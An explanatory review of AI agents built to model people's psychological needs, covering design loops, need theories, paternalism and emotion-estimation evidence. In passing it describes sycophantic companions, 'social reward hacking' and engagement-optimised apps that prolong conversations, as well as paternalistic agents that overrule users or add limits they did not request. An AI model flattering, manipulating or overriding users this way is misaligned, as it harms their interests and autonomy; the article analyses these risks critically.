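# AI agents designed around human psychological and social needs: designs, evidence and risks

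## What a needs-based AI agent is

A needs-based AI agent is a program that models a person's psychological and social needs and uses the model to choose its actions. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for such agents with the example of an older adult who has missed a dose of medication. Reminder software can send a second reminder, and a household robot can bring the tablet over, but neither response depends on why the person missed the dose. They may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects, or have decided to refuse the drug. A second reminder suits only the person who forgot. It could lead a confused person to take the dose twice, does nothing about side effects, and nags someone who has refused the drug.

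The name "combodied" joins *companion* and *body*. Ding and colleagues propose the agent and describe its working parts, but they report no experiments. The agent would attend to bodily health and learning as well as psychosocial needs, which are the psychological and social conditions a person requires to do well. The usual examples are autonomy, competence and connection to others, the three needs of self-determination theory.

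### One pass through the loop

AI researchers use the word *agent* for a system that takes in observations, keeps some internal picture of its situation, picks an action in pursuit of a goal and lets the result shape its next choice. In a needs-based agent the situation is a person. With the missed dose, one pass might go like this:

1. Observe. The pillbox has stayed shut this morning, and yesterday the person mentioned feeling dizzy. Speech, wearable sensors, calendars and medical records can all serve as evidence, most of it weak when it stands alone.
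2. Estimate. From such fragments the agent forms a state estimate, an uncertain inference about the person's present feelings, needs and circumstances. Side effects now look likelier than forgetting, though both remain possible.
3. Remember. Memory may hold that the doctor changed the prescription last week, and that the person switched off evening reminders in the spring. Ding and colleagues want a record of how the person took earlier help as well as a record of facts.
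4. Predict. A personal world model predicts how this one person's state will change under different actions. It compares another reminder, a question, a message to a relative and no action at all.
5. Act or stay silent. The rule that decides whether, when and how to act is the intervention policy. With the cause this unclear, a plain question is probably the best choice.
6. Learn. The person replies that the tablets make them dizzy. The answer corrects the estimate, goes into memory and changes what the agent predicts next time.

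Ding and colleagues separate prediction from action. The agent may not act just because it predicts that the person would benefit. Whether it may act depends on consent, safety and how easily a mistake could be undone, and its options always include asking, referring the matter to someone else and doing nothing. The person must also be able to see and correct what the agent has inferred about them. A chatbot that merely remembers a name or a watch that merely measures a pulse does not meet this standard.

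### Task agents and warm chatbots

Developers score most other AI agents, such as coding, browser and office agents, on whether they finish the task correctly and efficiently. Baloch and Khan (2026), in *Toward Human-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, surveyed research on agents that run on language models and concluded that most still treat intelligence as prediction, optimisation and task completion. This is fine for many jobs, but not for the missed dose, because the person can swallow the tablet and still be worse off. Ding and colleagues describe a less obvious case from office work, where an AI can improve a document but leave its author understanding less of it.

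A needs-based agent may use the same software as a task agent. Both might book a clinic appointment through an ordinary browser, but the needs-based agent's booking counts as a success only if it helps the person.

A chatbot that only sounds warm also falls short, but for a different reason. When told about the missed dose, it can reply that this must be hard, but that reply fits all four explanations equally well because the chatbot hasn't estimated which one is true. Park (2025), in *Significant Other AI*, describes existing empathic systems as reactive and short-term, with no autobiographical memory and no way to predict emotional difficulty. The point about prediction holds, but the claim about memory is probably too broad, since VentureBeat had already reported in 2025 that most chat platforms offered some form of it. Still, a store of remembered facts is much less than the life history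 Park has in mind.

### Approval, engagement and benefit

Affect is a person's momentary feeling, which psychologists usually describe by how pleasant and how intense it is. Wellbeing is broader and covers how well a person's life is going, both in how they feel and in how they function. Stopping the tablets might improve affect by the afternoon, as the dizziness lifts, but damage wellbeing over the year.

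Theorists disagree about what wellbeing consists of. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient by writers with a background in AI, reviews rival accounts: pleasure and the absence of suffering, getting what one wants, satisfying psychological needs, and living by one's values. It finds none of them decisive and settles for imperfect but workable measures. That seems reasonable for an engineer, as long as each study names its measure, because an agent that improves one score may not improve another.

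Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, get much of their manner from training on human approval. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The people comparing answers judge the text without seeing what happened to anyone who acted on it. Baloch and Khan describe the general problem that many AI systems optimise a measurable stand-in for what people want.

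One result can be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. People often like agreement, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to agree. Ding and colleagues add that in a companion, sycophancy can look like empathy. If the person with the tablets says that all doctors are fools, a sycophantic companion agrees, and the person may well feel understood.

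It follows that three quantities need separate names:

- Approval is how much the person likes the agent or its answers.
- Engagement is how often and how long they use it.
- Benefit is the difference the agent makes to their wellbeing, compared with how they would have fared without it.

A company can measure users' approval from ratings and their engagement from server logs. To measure benefit, it has to know about their lives outside the app and have some idea of what would have happened without it. According to The Gradient, engagement has guided the design of so much technology because time on a site is easy to count, while measures of wellbeing cost more and are not standardized.

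These quantities can also change independently. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) describes a month-long experiment with an exercise adviser. Users of the friendlier version liked it more and were keener to continue than users of the plain version, but they did not exercise more. Engagement can even fall because the agent helped, as when someone using a coaching app learns to manage alone and stops opening it.

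### Where the design comes from

The earliest precursor is affective computing, which Picard's *Affective Computing*, a 1995 report from the MIT Media Laboratory, defined as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". One of the report's scenarios is a computer piano teacher that monitors the pupil's face as well as their playing. If the pupil plays well and looks pleased, the teacher offers harder exercises. If it detects frustration and many errors, it slows down and offers encouragement. Distress without errors is harder to interpret. The piece may be a moving requiem or a piano key may have stuck, so the teacher may need to ask. As with the missed dose, one signal has several possible causes. Picard's teacher has a narrower goal than a needs-based agent, however, because it is meant to maximise pleasure and interest and minimise distress, which are all matters of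 affect during a lesson.

Bickmore and Picard extended the time span with relational agents, their name for software that builds long-term social and emotional relationships with its users. They had in mind the failure of Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip. They reasoned that it must have done well in short evaluations for Microsoft to release it, but many people came to loathe it after repeated contact. Their own agent was Laura, the animated exercise adviser in the experiment. Users talked to Laura for about ten minutes a day, choosing their replies from menus. A database stored details from earlier sessions, so if a user liked to exercise with a friend, Laura could ask about it later. Laura had memory and a range of actions but no prediction, because the designers scripted thirty conversations in advance and fixed the course of the relationship across them.

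Later work went in two directions. Calvo and Peters, an engineer and a designer, drew on psychology, philosophy and the study of human-computer interaction in *Positive Computing* (2014), a book about designing technology to support psychological wellbeing. This changed the goal from affect to wellbeing, but the approach applies to any product, including a word processor, and does not require software that models an individual user. XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese social chatbot, by contrast, combined emotional understanding with a model of the user. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) notes that its architecture was designed for sustained engagement.

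Language models then replaced the scripts. People could tire of the older chatbots. *Private Etymology* (2026) cites a study in which 118 people had seven conversations with one over three weeks and enjoyed them less over time. A language model can respond to almost anything a person writes, and developers have since built agents around such models, with a user profile, a memory, a planner, a set of actions and a channel for feedback. Those components cover much of the loop. In early 2024, OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT that let users tell it what to remember or let it pick up details itself.

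### Systems in use

Ding and colleagues compared twelve types of agent and judged that none connects every part of the loop. They worked from published research, so a particular product may do better or worse than its type as a whole.

General assistants with memory are the most widely used. They store facts and preferences from conversations and carry them from one session to the next. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory learns the user's "preferences, projects, and constraints", which don't include feelings or needs. The memory system that OpenAI replaced in June 2026 could hold contradictory entries. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a user who is training for a marathon and has sprained an ankle. A state estimate would treat the marathon as a goal and the ankle as a present condition, a distinction missing from a list of facts.

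ChatGPT users can now read and correct a summary of what it remembers, which The Decoder describes as sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Their control is partial. According to OpenAI, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant refer to a matter less often but does not delete its source. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects to companies marketing such memory as "being known", because an entry may record what the system inferred a person meant rather than what they said. This objection is serious for a needs-based agent, because an inference is hard to correct when it looks like something the person said.

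Some assistants have also begun to act unprompted. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, thinks this helps people who do not know what to ask for. Meta's Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch, according to Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (2026). An intervention policy includes both acting first and choosing the moment by estimating what the person needs. Neither column describes an assistant that chooses the moment this way.

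Wellbeing coaches, of which Laura was an early example, help people work towards a goal such as exercise, sleep or a calmer routine. They remember goals, follow progress, remind and encourage, so they are strongest at the acting end of the loop. They tend to know little about the person beyond the habit in question. Ding and colleagues find that personalised agents in general adapt to preferences without a causal model of how the user changes. A coach without such a model can tell that someone skipped a week but not whether pressing them would help.

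Companion apps such as Replika focus most on emotion. They respond with empathy, invite people to talk about themselves and maintain emotional continuity between conversations. Ding and colleagues fault them for blurred roles, possible sycophancy and weak protection against emotional dependence. A companion may learn from each response, but if its developer rewards it for the time users spend in the app, it learns to prolong the conversation.

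Health agents have the most detailed observations of their users. They track symptoms and support people in taking medication, and research systems such as PHIA and Health-LLM also interpret readings from wearable devices. Ding and colleagues note that researchers usually test how well these systems interpret data, and seldom test a full course of care with its refusals, referrals and delayed results. They also find health agents weak at handling uncertainty and at passing a case to a human. An agent that follows up a missed dose also has to remember health information, which brings its own difficulties. CareCall, a Korean chatbot that telephones people who live alone, became more familiar to its users once it had long-term memory, and they told it more, but *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) reports that this memory raised concerns about privacy and about how the chatbot handled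 chronic illness.

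## Theories of human need that designs use

Designers of agents that act on a person's needs usually take their theory of what people need from psychology. Psychologists based these theories on surveys, diaries and experiments that mostly did not involve AI. The proposals for applying the theories to AI argue for designs and describe how they might work, but do not test whether they help anyone.

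### Self-determination theory

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory from research on motivation. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (Martela and Ryan, 2023) defines the theory's three needs as kinds of experience. Autonomy is the feeling that one endorses what one is doing and does it willingly. Competence is the feeling of being effective. Relatedness is the feeling of being connected to important others and cared for by them. Because these are experiences, an observer cannot infer them from a person's circumstances alone. Someone who lives alone may have close friends, and a manager who makes decisions all day may feel pressured into each one. Each need matters separately, so plenty of competence does not make up for a lack of relatedness.

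Martela and Ryan give five tests for calling something a need. People should feel better when it is satisfied and worse when it is frustrated. Over the long run, people whose need is met should function better, for example because they have friends to turn to. Satisfying the need should also help explain why other things benefit people. Better transport, for example, may improve older people's wellbeing by giving them more autonomy. Finally, these effects should hold across cultures and ages. Martela and Ryan think the three needs pass, but they leave the list open. Researchers are also examining safety and beneficence (the sense of doing good for others) as candidates.

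### Satisfaction, frustration and the questionnaire

*The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020), the manual of the theory's most popular questionnaire, distinguishes low satisfaction of a need from frustration of that need. An employee who feels no strong bond with colleagues on a particular day has low relatedness satisfaction, while one who feels isolated and excluded has relatedness frustration, which is worse. Frustration always brings low satisfaction, but low satisfaction can occur without frustration. An agent should distinguish the two, since the first employee may need no help.

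The questionnaire has 24 statements, eight for each need, half about satisfaction and half about frustration. *Parental Autonomy Support, Parental Psychological Control and Chinese University Students' Behavior Regulation*, which used the questionnaire, gives examples such as "I feel my choices express who I really am" for autonomy satisfaction and "I feel pressured to do too many things" for autonomy frustration. The scale's developers began with 42 statements and shortened the list after testing it in Peru, China, Belgium and the United States. Need satisfaction was associated mainly with life satisfaction and vitality, while need frustration was associated with depressive symptoms. Researchers have since adapted the scale for daily diaries, children, workplaces, romantic partners and astronauts.

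The scale may not measure need satisfaction and need frustration as two separate things. Murphy, Watts and colleagues, in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales probably do not validly…*, analysed eight samples and concluded that the frustration statements probably fail to capture frustration. In 2025, Payne and Schimmack found that the scale measures three needs, each on a single continuum from frustrated to satisfied. Part of the problem may be that the satisfaction statements are worded positively and the frustration statements negatively. If people respond differently to the two kinds of wording, their scores could form two clusters even if the statements measure only one thing.

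This criticism does not undermine the idea of three needs. Being shut out may still differ from merely lacking a bond, but an agent's designer should not rely on this questionnaire to detect the difference.

### Evidence across cultures

A universal need should matter about equally everywhere. Martela and Ryan cite Gallup survey data from 155 countries, in which measures of the three needs predicted people's feelings and their ratings of their lives about equally well across world regions. They also cite a pooled analysis of 36 samples that found no difference between the United States and East Asia in how strongly autonomy correlated with wellbeing, which counts against the view that autonomy is a Western preference. Need satisfaction was also associated with wellbeing among poor Chinese migrant workers and among South African students in unsafe surroundings, even after accounting for how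 safe they felt.

In the four-country study, the link held even for people who placed little value on the needs or did not want them met. This suggests that an agent can't always learn what would do people good by asking them what they want. But an overconfident designer could use the finding as an excuse to ignore what people say.

The evidence is broad, but it has weaknesses. Ryan co-founded the theory that he and Martela defend, and people who developed the scale wrote its manual. Much of the cross-cultural evidence comes from correlating answers that the same people gave in one survey, so a cheerful person may rate both their autonomy and their life highly. Martela and Ryan also point to longitudinal studies and experiments, which are better evidence of cause. Equal correlations also do not show that people in different cultures would give up the same amount of money or family harmony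 for more autonomy.

### Other lists of needs

Designers can choose from many other lists of needs. In *Beyond Maslow's Pyramid*, Desmet and Fokkinga (2020) found lists ranging from three needs to 161. This section covers self-determination theory and four alternatives.

| List | Needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | Research on motivation and wellbeing |
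| Maslow's hierarchy | Physiological, safety, social, esteem, self-actualisation | Maslow's theory of motivation |
| Alderfer's three groups | Existence, relatedness, growth | A revision of Maslow |
| Delft typology | Autonomy, beauty, comfort, community, competence, fitness, impact, morality, purpose, recognition, relatedness, security, stimulation | A comparison of six earlier lists and Maslow's writings |
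| Circle of Needs and Fulfillment | Safety, affirmation, competence, superiority, stimulation, meaning, libido | One psychiatrist's practice and reading |

Abraham Maslow's hierarchy is probably the theory of need that designers cite most. Desmet and Fokkinga, who teach design at Delft University of Technology, say their students apply it wholeheartedly. Desmet and Fokkinga break the theory into eight claims and judge that five have held up, including that needs drive behaviour, that they are universal and that wellbeing requires all of them to some degree. Their main evidence is a study by Tay and Diener of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. They reject the three claims about ordering, which are that only unmet needs motivate people, that needs run from basic to complex, and that a higher need lies dormant until the person has satisfied the one below.

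People pursue several of the needs in Maslow's hierarchy at once, rather than in order. Studies of people in poverty found that they still pursue love, esteem and beauty while struggling for food and shelter. Maslow later wrote that most people are partly satisfied and partly dissatisfied in all their needs at once. The top level, self-actualisation, is also problematic because it covers creativity, justice, play, spirituality and much else, and placing it highest reflects an individualistic society. These problems matter for agents because some designs use Maslow's levels to choose which memories to bring up. An agent that followed the order strictly would put off a lonely person's wish for company until it had dealt with their rent.

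In 1969, Clayton Alderfer reduced Maslow's five levels to three groups: existence (material and bodily needs), relatedness (relationships with other people) and growth (developing one's abilities). In his theory, all three can operate at once, and people who cannot satisfy a higher need may put more effort into a lower one. This makes it more useful to an agent than Maslow's pyramid, because it could explain why someone whose friendships are failing might suddenly care a great deal about money. However, "growth" is nearly as vague as Maslow's "self-actualisation".

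Desmet and Fokkinga wanted something more detailed than either. They compared six published lists with Maslow's writings, settled disagreements by discussion, and kept thirteen needs that met five criteria, including that a need should be universal and should not derive from another need. They then illustrated each need with four sub-needs, such as financial security under security. The list works well as a vocabulary for designers, who can use it to ask which needs a product serves and which it harms. High heels, for example, serve beauty but harm comfort. The list is a classification rather than a tested theory, and it cannot predict which need will matter to a particular person on a given day.

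A clinical psychiatrist proposed the Circle of Needs and Fulfillment for AI on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning. The accompanying advice is often sensible. For example, if a user says the chatbot is their only friend, it should ask what makes talking to it easier than talking to people, and it should not promise to always be there. But the list of needs is based on clinical impressions. It leaves out autonomy and includes superiority, a sense of being distinct from others, which would give an agent designed to satisfy that need a standing reason to flatter users.

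The list of needs an agent is designed around can change what it does. Suppose a student asks it to write a difficult paragraph. An agent using the Delft list has to weigh the student's comfort, which writing the paragraph serves, against their competence, which it perhaps harms. Self-determination theory doesn't include a need for comfort, so an agent using it has much less to weigh against the possible harm to competence.

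### Needs, wants and preferences

Designers have to separate needs from wants. In *Needs and artificial intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) use "need" for something necessary to a person's wellbeing or functioning, as opposed to a wish, craving or desire. They also distinguish a need from its satisfiers, the things that could meet it. A person who needs better nutrition might get it from carrots, cauliflower or rice, depending on where they are and what they will eat. One satisfier can serve several needs, and the best satisfier for a need can change while the need stays the same. People usually ask an AI for a satisfier. For example, someone who asks for a daily reminder to phone their brother may need relatedness, and a shared meal might meet that need better.

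Human and Watkins call for "needs-aware AI", meaning AI whose developers build an explicit idea of needs into its design, operation and evaluation. They observe that people talk about AI serving human needs without defining "needs". They find that developers often assume people can tell their needs from their wants, can express those needs in a form a machine understands, and should have them put ahead of everyone else's. Developers also assume that the AI can work out what would satisfy a need in a given situation. If nobody examines these assumptions, designs will rely on guesses about what other people need. Measurable needs would also give developers something to weigh against commercial pressure.

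Measurement is the weak point, since Human and Watkins accept that there is no agreed definition of need and count at least five in health care alone. Self-determination theory partly solves this for psychological needs with definitions and a questionnaire, but it is little help with the needs of organisations or whole societies, which Human and Watkins also want AI to consider. They warn that a system able to identify people's needs could use that information to manipulate them, and that choosing which satisfier to offer can be lucrative, which they compare to lawmakers profiting from their own laws.

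A preference is what a person would choose, and developers record preferences when they train chatbots on human approval. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Positive Alignment* that users may prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to real understanding. But a needs-based agent cannot just ignore preferences, because autonomy is itself one of the needs, and an agent that keeps overruling someone for their own good will frustrate it.

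### From a need to a design requirement

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Much of it treats those goals as fixed before the person starts using the system. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption fails when someone uses an AI for months and comes to see it as a companion, because the relationship changes both what the person wants and how they judge the AI. Their approval then becomes a poor check on whether the AI is serving them. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other. It warns of social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social and emotional cues to win approval or engagement in ways that harm the user's longer-term interests.

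They set out three dilemmas, each tied to one need in self-determination theory:

- **Competence: present or future wellbeing?** Instant help can give a shallow sense of mastery while a skill fades. Kirk and colleagues suggest "friction by design", where the system deliberately makes help a little harder to get. The requirement might be that a tutor asks for an attempt before showing the answer, if the learner has agreed to work that way.
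- **Autonomy: whose choice is it?** People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so an agent that becomes a trusted companion also becomes more persuasive. A designer could require it to give its reasons and show alternatives. Telling a legitimate change of mind from undue influence remains difficult, and Kirk and colleagues offer no test for it.
- **Relatedness: AI or human company?** A companion that never disagrees may comfort a lonely person and leave them less practised at compromise and conflict. One possible requirement is that the agent helps people keep up their other relationships and never competes for their time.

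Kirk and colleagues describe the tensions more fully than the solutions. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) goes further towards a specification. It proposes AI for extended reality (virtual and augmented reality displays) and turns each need into roles that software can play. A tutor supports competence by guiding a trainee electrician's hands through a task with arrows and ghosted examples. An "agentic worker" supports autonomy by drafting work that a person must approve and can reverse. A social facilitator supports relatedness by showing negotiators how evenly they are sharing the speaking time. In every role, the system must make its intentions and uncertainty visible, adjust its help as the person learns, and let the person refuse or override it.

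Even a requirement this detailed can contain an unstated judgement about what is good for the user. One of Piumsomboon's autonomy examples is a calendar that highlights weeks for recovery and asks for confirmation before the user overrides a rest day. Users who asked for help resting more would probably welcome this, but others would find that the calendar favours rest when they hadn't asked for that.

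### Who decides what a good life is

An old objection to any list of needs is that whoever writes it imposes their own view of a good life. An agent built on self-determination theory might record a loss of autonomy and competence when a woman gives up her career to care for her father, though she might say that she is doing her duty and that her life is going well.

Defenders of the theory reasonably answer that autonomy in their sense means acting willingly, so a person who embraces a duty can have plenty of it, and people can satisfy the same need through very different lives. Another reply, from Piumsomboon, is to prescribe a procedure and leave the values to the people involved. If people can see an agent's influence, adjust its help and refuse it, they can follow their own commitments, whether those centre on the individual, the family or the community. Piumsomboon admits that this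 is not neutral either, because someone still chooses what to make visible.

The positive alignment proposal gives the user more say. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that most alignment work tries to prevent harm but gives AI no positive goal. They compare this to psychology before it began to study flourishing as well as illness. They want safe AI that also supports flourishing, as users and communities define it for themselves. A person could authorise an agent to hold them to their long-term goals, which Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance, or choose one that simply follows instructions. They contrast consented guidance with a system whose makers set the goals on the user's behalf.

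Consent answers much of the charge of paternalism, but not all of it, because Laukkonen and colleagues describe preferences as unstable and open to influence from technology. After six months with a persuasive agent, a user's idea of flourishing may come partly from the agent. Because long studies are hard to run, Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest using short-term changes in autonomy, competence and relatedness to predict flourishing. If developers then train agents to raise those scores, the goal again becomes a fixed list of needs, whatever the user wrote.

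Using the list as a set of questions is more defensible. An agent that detects that the carer is working less could ask whether she misses work, and accept her answer. The agent would be wrong to treat a low competence score as a problem to fix.

### Autonomy and doing things alone

Designers often take autonomy to mean managing without other people. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers on technology that supports disabled people's social lives and found that this literature equates autonomy with independence. Yet disabled people often prefer help. In one study the paper cites, some wheelchair users found a device not worth the effort and preferred to have a carer do the task. Choosing to rely on others is compatible with autonomy, and a person forced by circumstances to cope alone can lose it.

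The confusion comes from how designers use self-determination theory, not from the theory itself. In *Convivial Conversational Agents*, Calvo and Peters (2025) stress that the theory defines autonomy as willingness, so someone can autonomously hand over control or put others first. Tyack and Mekler, cited by Jang and colleagues, reviewed 259 papers on games and found that many used the theory's vocabulary and questionnaires without engaging with its claims, and often treated autonomy as control or choice.

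Jang and colleagues think autonomy is too weak a goal. They propose "relational sovereignty", a person's recognised power to decide when to act alone, when to accept help, and on whose terms. This adds to the idea of autonomy because a person can feel willing without having that power. For example, a man may be content for his daughter and his clinic to run his medication, although nobody asked him and he could not change the arrangement if he tried. His answers to a questionnaire would suggest that his need for autonomy was met, but Jang and colleagues would consider his sovereignty conditional on other people's goodwill.

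Teaching someone to manage alone is therefore only sometimes the right aim for an agent. Laukkonen and colleagues propose judging an agent by whether it helps a person finish a task while building their skill to do it, or at least supervise it, without help later. This test suits a student learning to write much better than a man who wants his daughter to handle his tablets, because an agent that kept training him to do it himself would be working against his choice.

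Calvo and Peters, who work on dementia care, warn that the theory's questionnaires record what individuals say about themselves and miss effects on a couple or a family. For example, an agent that advises someone with dementia on where to live also changes the lives of the people who care for them, and the scores of the person with dementia could rise even as a carer withdraws.

### Can a machine satisfy relatedness?

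An agent can help with competence or autonomy without being what the person needs, but it may respond to the need for relatedness by offering itself as a companion. Kirk and colleagues accept that an AI companion may satisfy this need in some ways, since it can give steady emotional support and ease loneliness. They also argue that the relationship is significant because the user perceives it as one, and that whether the AI feels anything in return is largely irrelevant.

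This fits a theory that defines needs as experiences. If relatedness is the feeling of being connected and cared for, a machine that produces the feeling would seem to satisfy the need. The Delft definition is stricter, requiring warm, mutual, trusting relationships with people. A companion app can express concern, but current AI does not care about its user as a friend does, and it loses nothing if the user leaves.

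The questionnaire cannot show which of these views is correct. One of its statements is "I feel that the people I care about also care about me". A user who counts the companion among those people will agree, and one who does not may disagree, even if their lives are otherwise identical.

Martela and Ryan think people evolved to find certain experiences rewarding because those experiences helped them survive and do well. Friends, for example, notice when someone is ill, lend them money and introduce them to other people. A machine that supplies only the feeling of friendship could pass Martela and Ryan's test of making people feel better but fail their test of long-term functioning. It might even remove the discomfort that would have led a lonely person to look for company. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often comes before stronger attachment to an AI, which could start a cycle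 of growing reliance on it. But the feeling alone may be worth having for someone who is housebound and has no one to call.

Until there is evidence of long-term benefits, designers have reason to treat comfort from a machine as relief from loneliness and to assume that the need for relatedness is still unmet. An agent can help people meet that need through each other by giving them something to do together. For example, Calvo and Peters describe exercises for a voice assistant that people with early dementia and their carers use to practise mindfulness together.

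## Estimating and predicting a person's state

A theory of needs gives an agent a list of things to look for in people. The agent then has to work out how a particular person is doing today and what would change that. No sensor measures loneliness, fatigue or a frustrated need for autonomy, so the agent has to infer them from evidence such as messages, pulse readings or missed appointments.

### From a heartbeat to a suggestion

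Ding and colleagues split this work into five stages, which they illustrate with a raised heart rate:

1. Observation: a watch records a raised heart rate.
2. Event: the person has been exercising, and their heart rate is slow to come down afterwards.
3. Inferred state: the person may be fatigued.
4. Predicted trajectory: if they go on exercising, recovery will slow further over the next hour.
5. Permitted action: the agent recommends stopping, if its intervention policy allows this.

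Each step adds a claim that the earlier evidence does not contain, and each can fail differently. The step from observation to event fails if the watch is loose, if someone else is wearing it, or if its clock is out of sync with the phone's, so that a run seems to start after the rise in pulse it caused. A gap in the readings may only mean that the battery was flat. Agreement between sensors is reassuring but not conclusive, because they can share a fault.

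An agent can't reliably infer a person's state from an event when another explanation fits. Slow recovery can also result from hot weather, dehydration, illness or some medicines. A weather report of a hot day and a later message about feeling tired would make overexertion more plausible, but would not be enough for a diagnosis. If the remaining explanations matter, the agent should ask the person about them.

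Forecasting a person's recovery requires knowing how they usually recover, which differs between a trained runner and someone getting over flu. Recovery also depends on what the person does next. Even a correct forecast may not justify interrupting them, for example if they are in the last mile of a race or have already put off one suggestion to rest.

Errors accumulate across the four steps. If each step were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all four would be right only about 66% of the time. A single confidence score would not show which step was uncertain. Ding and colleagues want the agent to store its observations separately from its inferences, along with the source, time, signal quality and any contradictory evidence. If the agent wrongly inferred from a pulse reading that a user was tired, the user could then correct the inference without disputing the reading.

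### What counts as a correct estimate

In most large collections of speech and text used to score emotion estimates, observers have labelled the emotion they think the speaker or writer is expressing. To help a person, an agent must identify what they feel, which can differ from what observers perceive. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, outside readers judged some messages neutral even though the writers had reported annoyance.

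*MAD* (2026) uses a third kind of label. It reports an experiment on brain, heart, eye and muscle signals from 17 people, and labels each recording by the stimulus the researchers presented. A model that scores well on this data can tell the stimuli apart, but it may not be able to identify what people felt, because a stimulus may not produce the intended feeling.

Self-report is the better test for an agent, though a short self-report leaves a lot out. One participant in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) chose the label "Depressed" and then wrote about a spouse who would not listen, exhaustion and a puffy face. A model that predicted "depressed" would have been correct but would have missed the problem in the marriage, which an agent would need to know about to help.

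### Text

Text is the most explicit evidence an agent has, because people can state their feelings, goals and limits directly. But they also leave things out, exaggerate, or say what sounds acceptable.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to upload their own posts and label them with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts. Their labels were compared with the writers' own using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and wrongly added labels. The models scored 0.40. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better, but the low human scores suggest that many posts do not contain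 enough information about how the writer felt.

A companion that already knows something about the person has an easier job. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, built an emotional support agent on a recent language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 19 people used it for 14 days. They described something that had happened, and the agent estimated how they felt. Before the conversation began, and without seeing the estimate, they rated themselves on three nine-point scales. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, arousal is how intense or energetic it is, and dominance is how much in control the person feels. Over 1,093 sessions the estimates compared with the self-ratings as follows, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship:

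| Scale | Correlation | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Dominance | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.65 |

The agent could usually tell good moods from bad. When Quan and colleagues reduced each scale to low and high, it classified valence correctly 78% of the time, compared with 52% by chance, and arousal 62% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. One participant said it interpreted her emotions as "way too extreme", and another said it mistook venting for anger.

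The agent's prompt followed appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how a person judges an event. This guidance helped a little. Without it, the same model's average error on valence was 1.33 points, compared with 1.68 for a method that added up the emotional ratings of individual words. Most of the improvement over the word-rating method therefore came from using a language model to interpret the situation.

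The valence result is good, but it comes from a small group aged 18 to 33, most of them very familiar with AI. The correlation also pools everyone's sessions, so it may partly reflect differences in how cheerful people generally are, which the agent could infer from an initial interview. The agent's errors on valence did not clearly shrink over the two weeks.

Participants rated how well the agent understood them at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but this rating was almost unrelated to how accurate the agent's estimates were. Participants never saw the estimates, so they were judging the conversation. A developer therefore can't check a state estimate by asking users whether they feel understood.

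### Voice

Quan and colleagues' agent turned speech into text before estimating anything, which discarded pitch, pace and volume. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) gives reason to doubt that adding the sound back would improve the agent's estimates of arousal.

In one study, researchers trained models on podcast recordings labelled by observers, then tested them on different speakers who had also rated themselves. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which is like an ordinary correlation but also penalises estimates that are consistently too high or too low. On one collection of unscripted monologues, the audio model's arousal estimates agreed fairly well with observers' ratings (0.48) but hardly at all with the speakers' own (0.03). People may sound calm without feeling calm. For valence, most models reached about 0.3 with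 speakers' self-ratings.

Results were better on a collection of acted conversations, where the audio model reached 0.53 for arousal. But those speakers rated themselves after watching recordings of themselves, so they were partly observers too.

El-Tawil and colleagues also found that agreement depended on how personally significant a passage was to its speaker, as graded by a language model. In the monologues, the best agreement on valence rose to 0.8 for the most significant passages and was close to zero for trivial ones. A weakness is that the same language model graded the passages and produced the best estimates. If the pattern holds, an agent should trust its reading of someone describing a bereavement far more than its reading of small talk.

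A single feature of speech is weak evidence of a person's state. A pause, for example, can come from thought, distraction, tiredness or a slow network. Ding and colleagues suggest looking only for lasting changes from how the speaker normally sounds.

### Faces

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. One tradition, associated with Paul Ekman, holds that a few basic emotions have characteristic expressions that people recognise across cultures. Many face-reading programs use its short list of emotions. Critics such as Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that people show the same emotion in different ways, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. A scowl, for example, may mean anger or just concentration.

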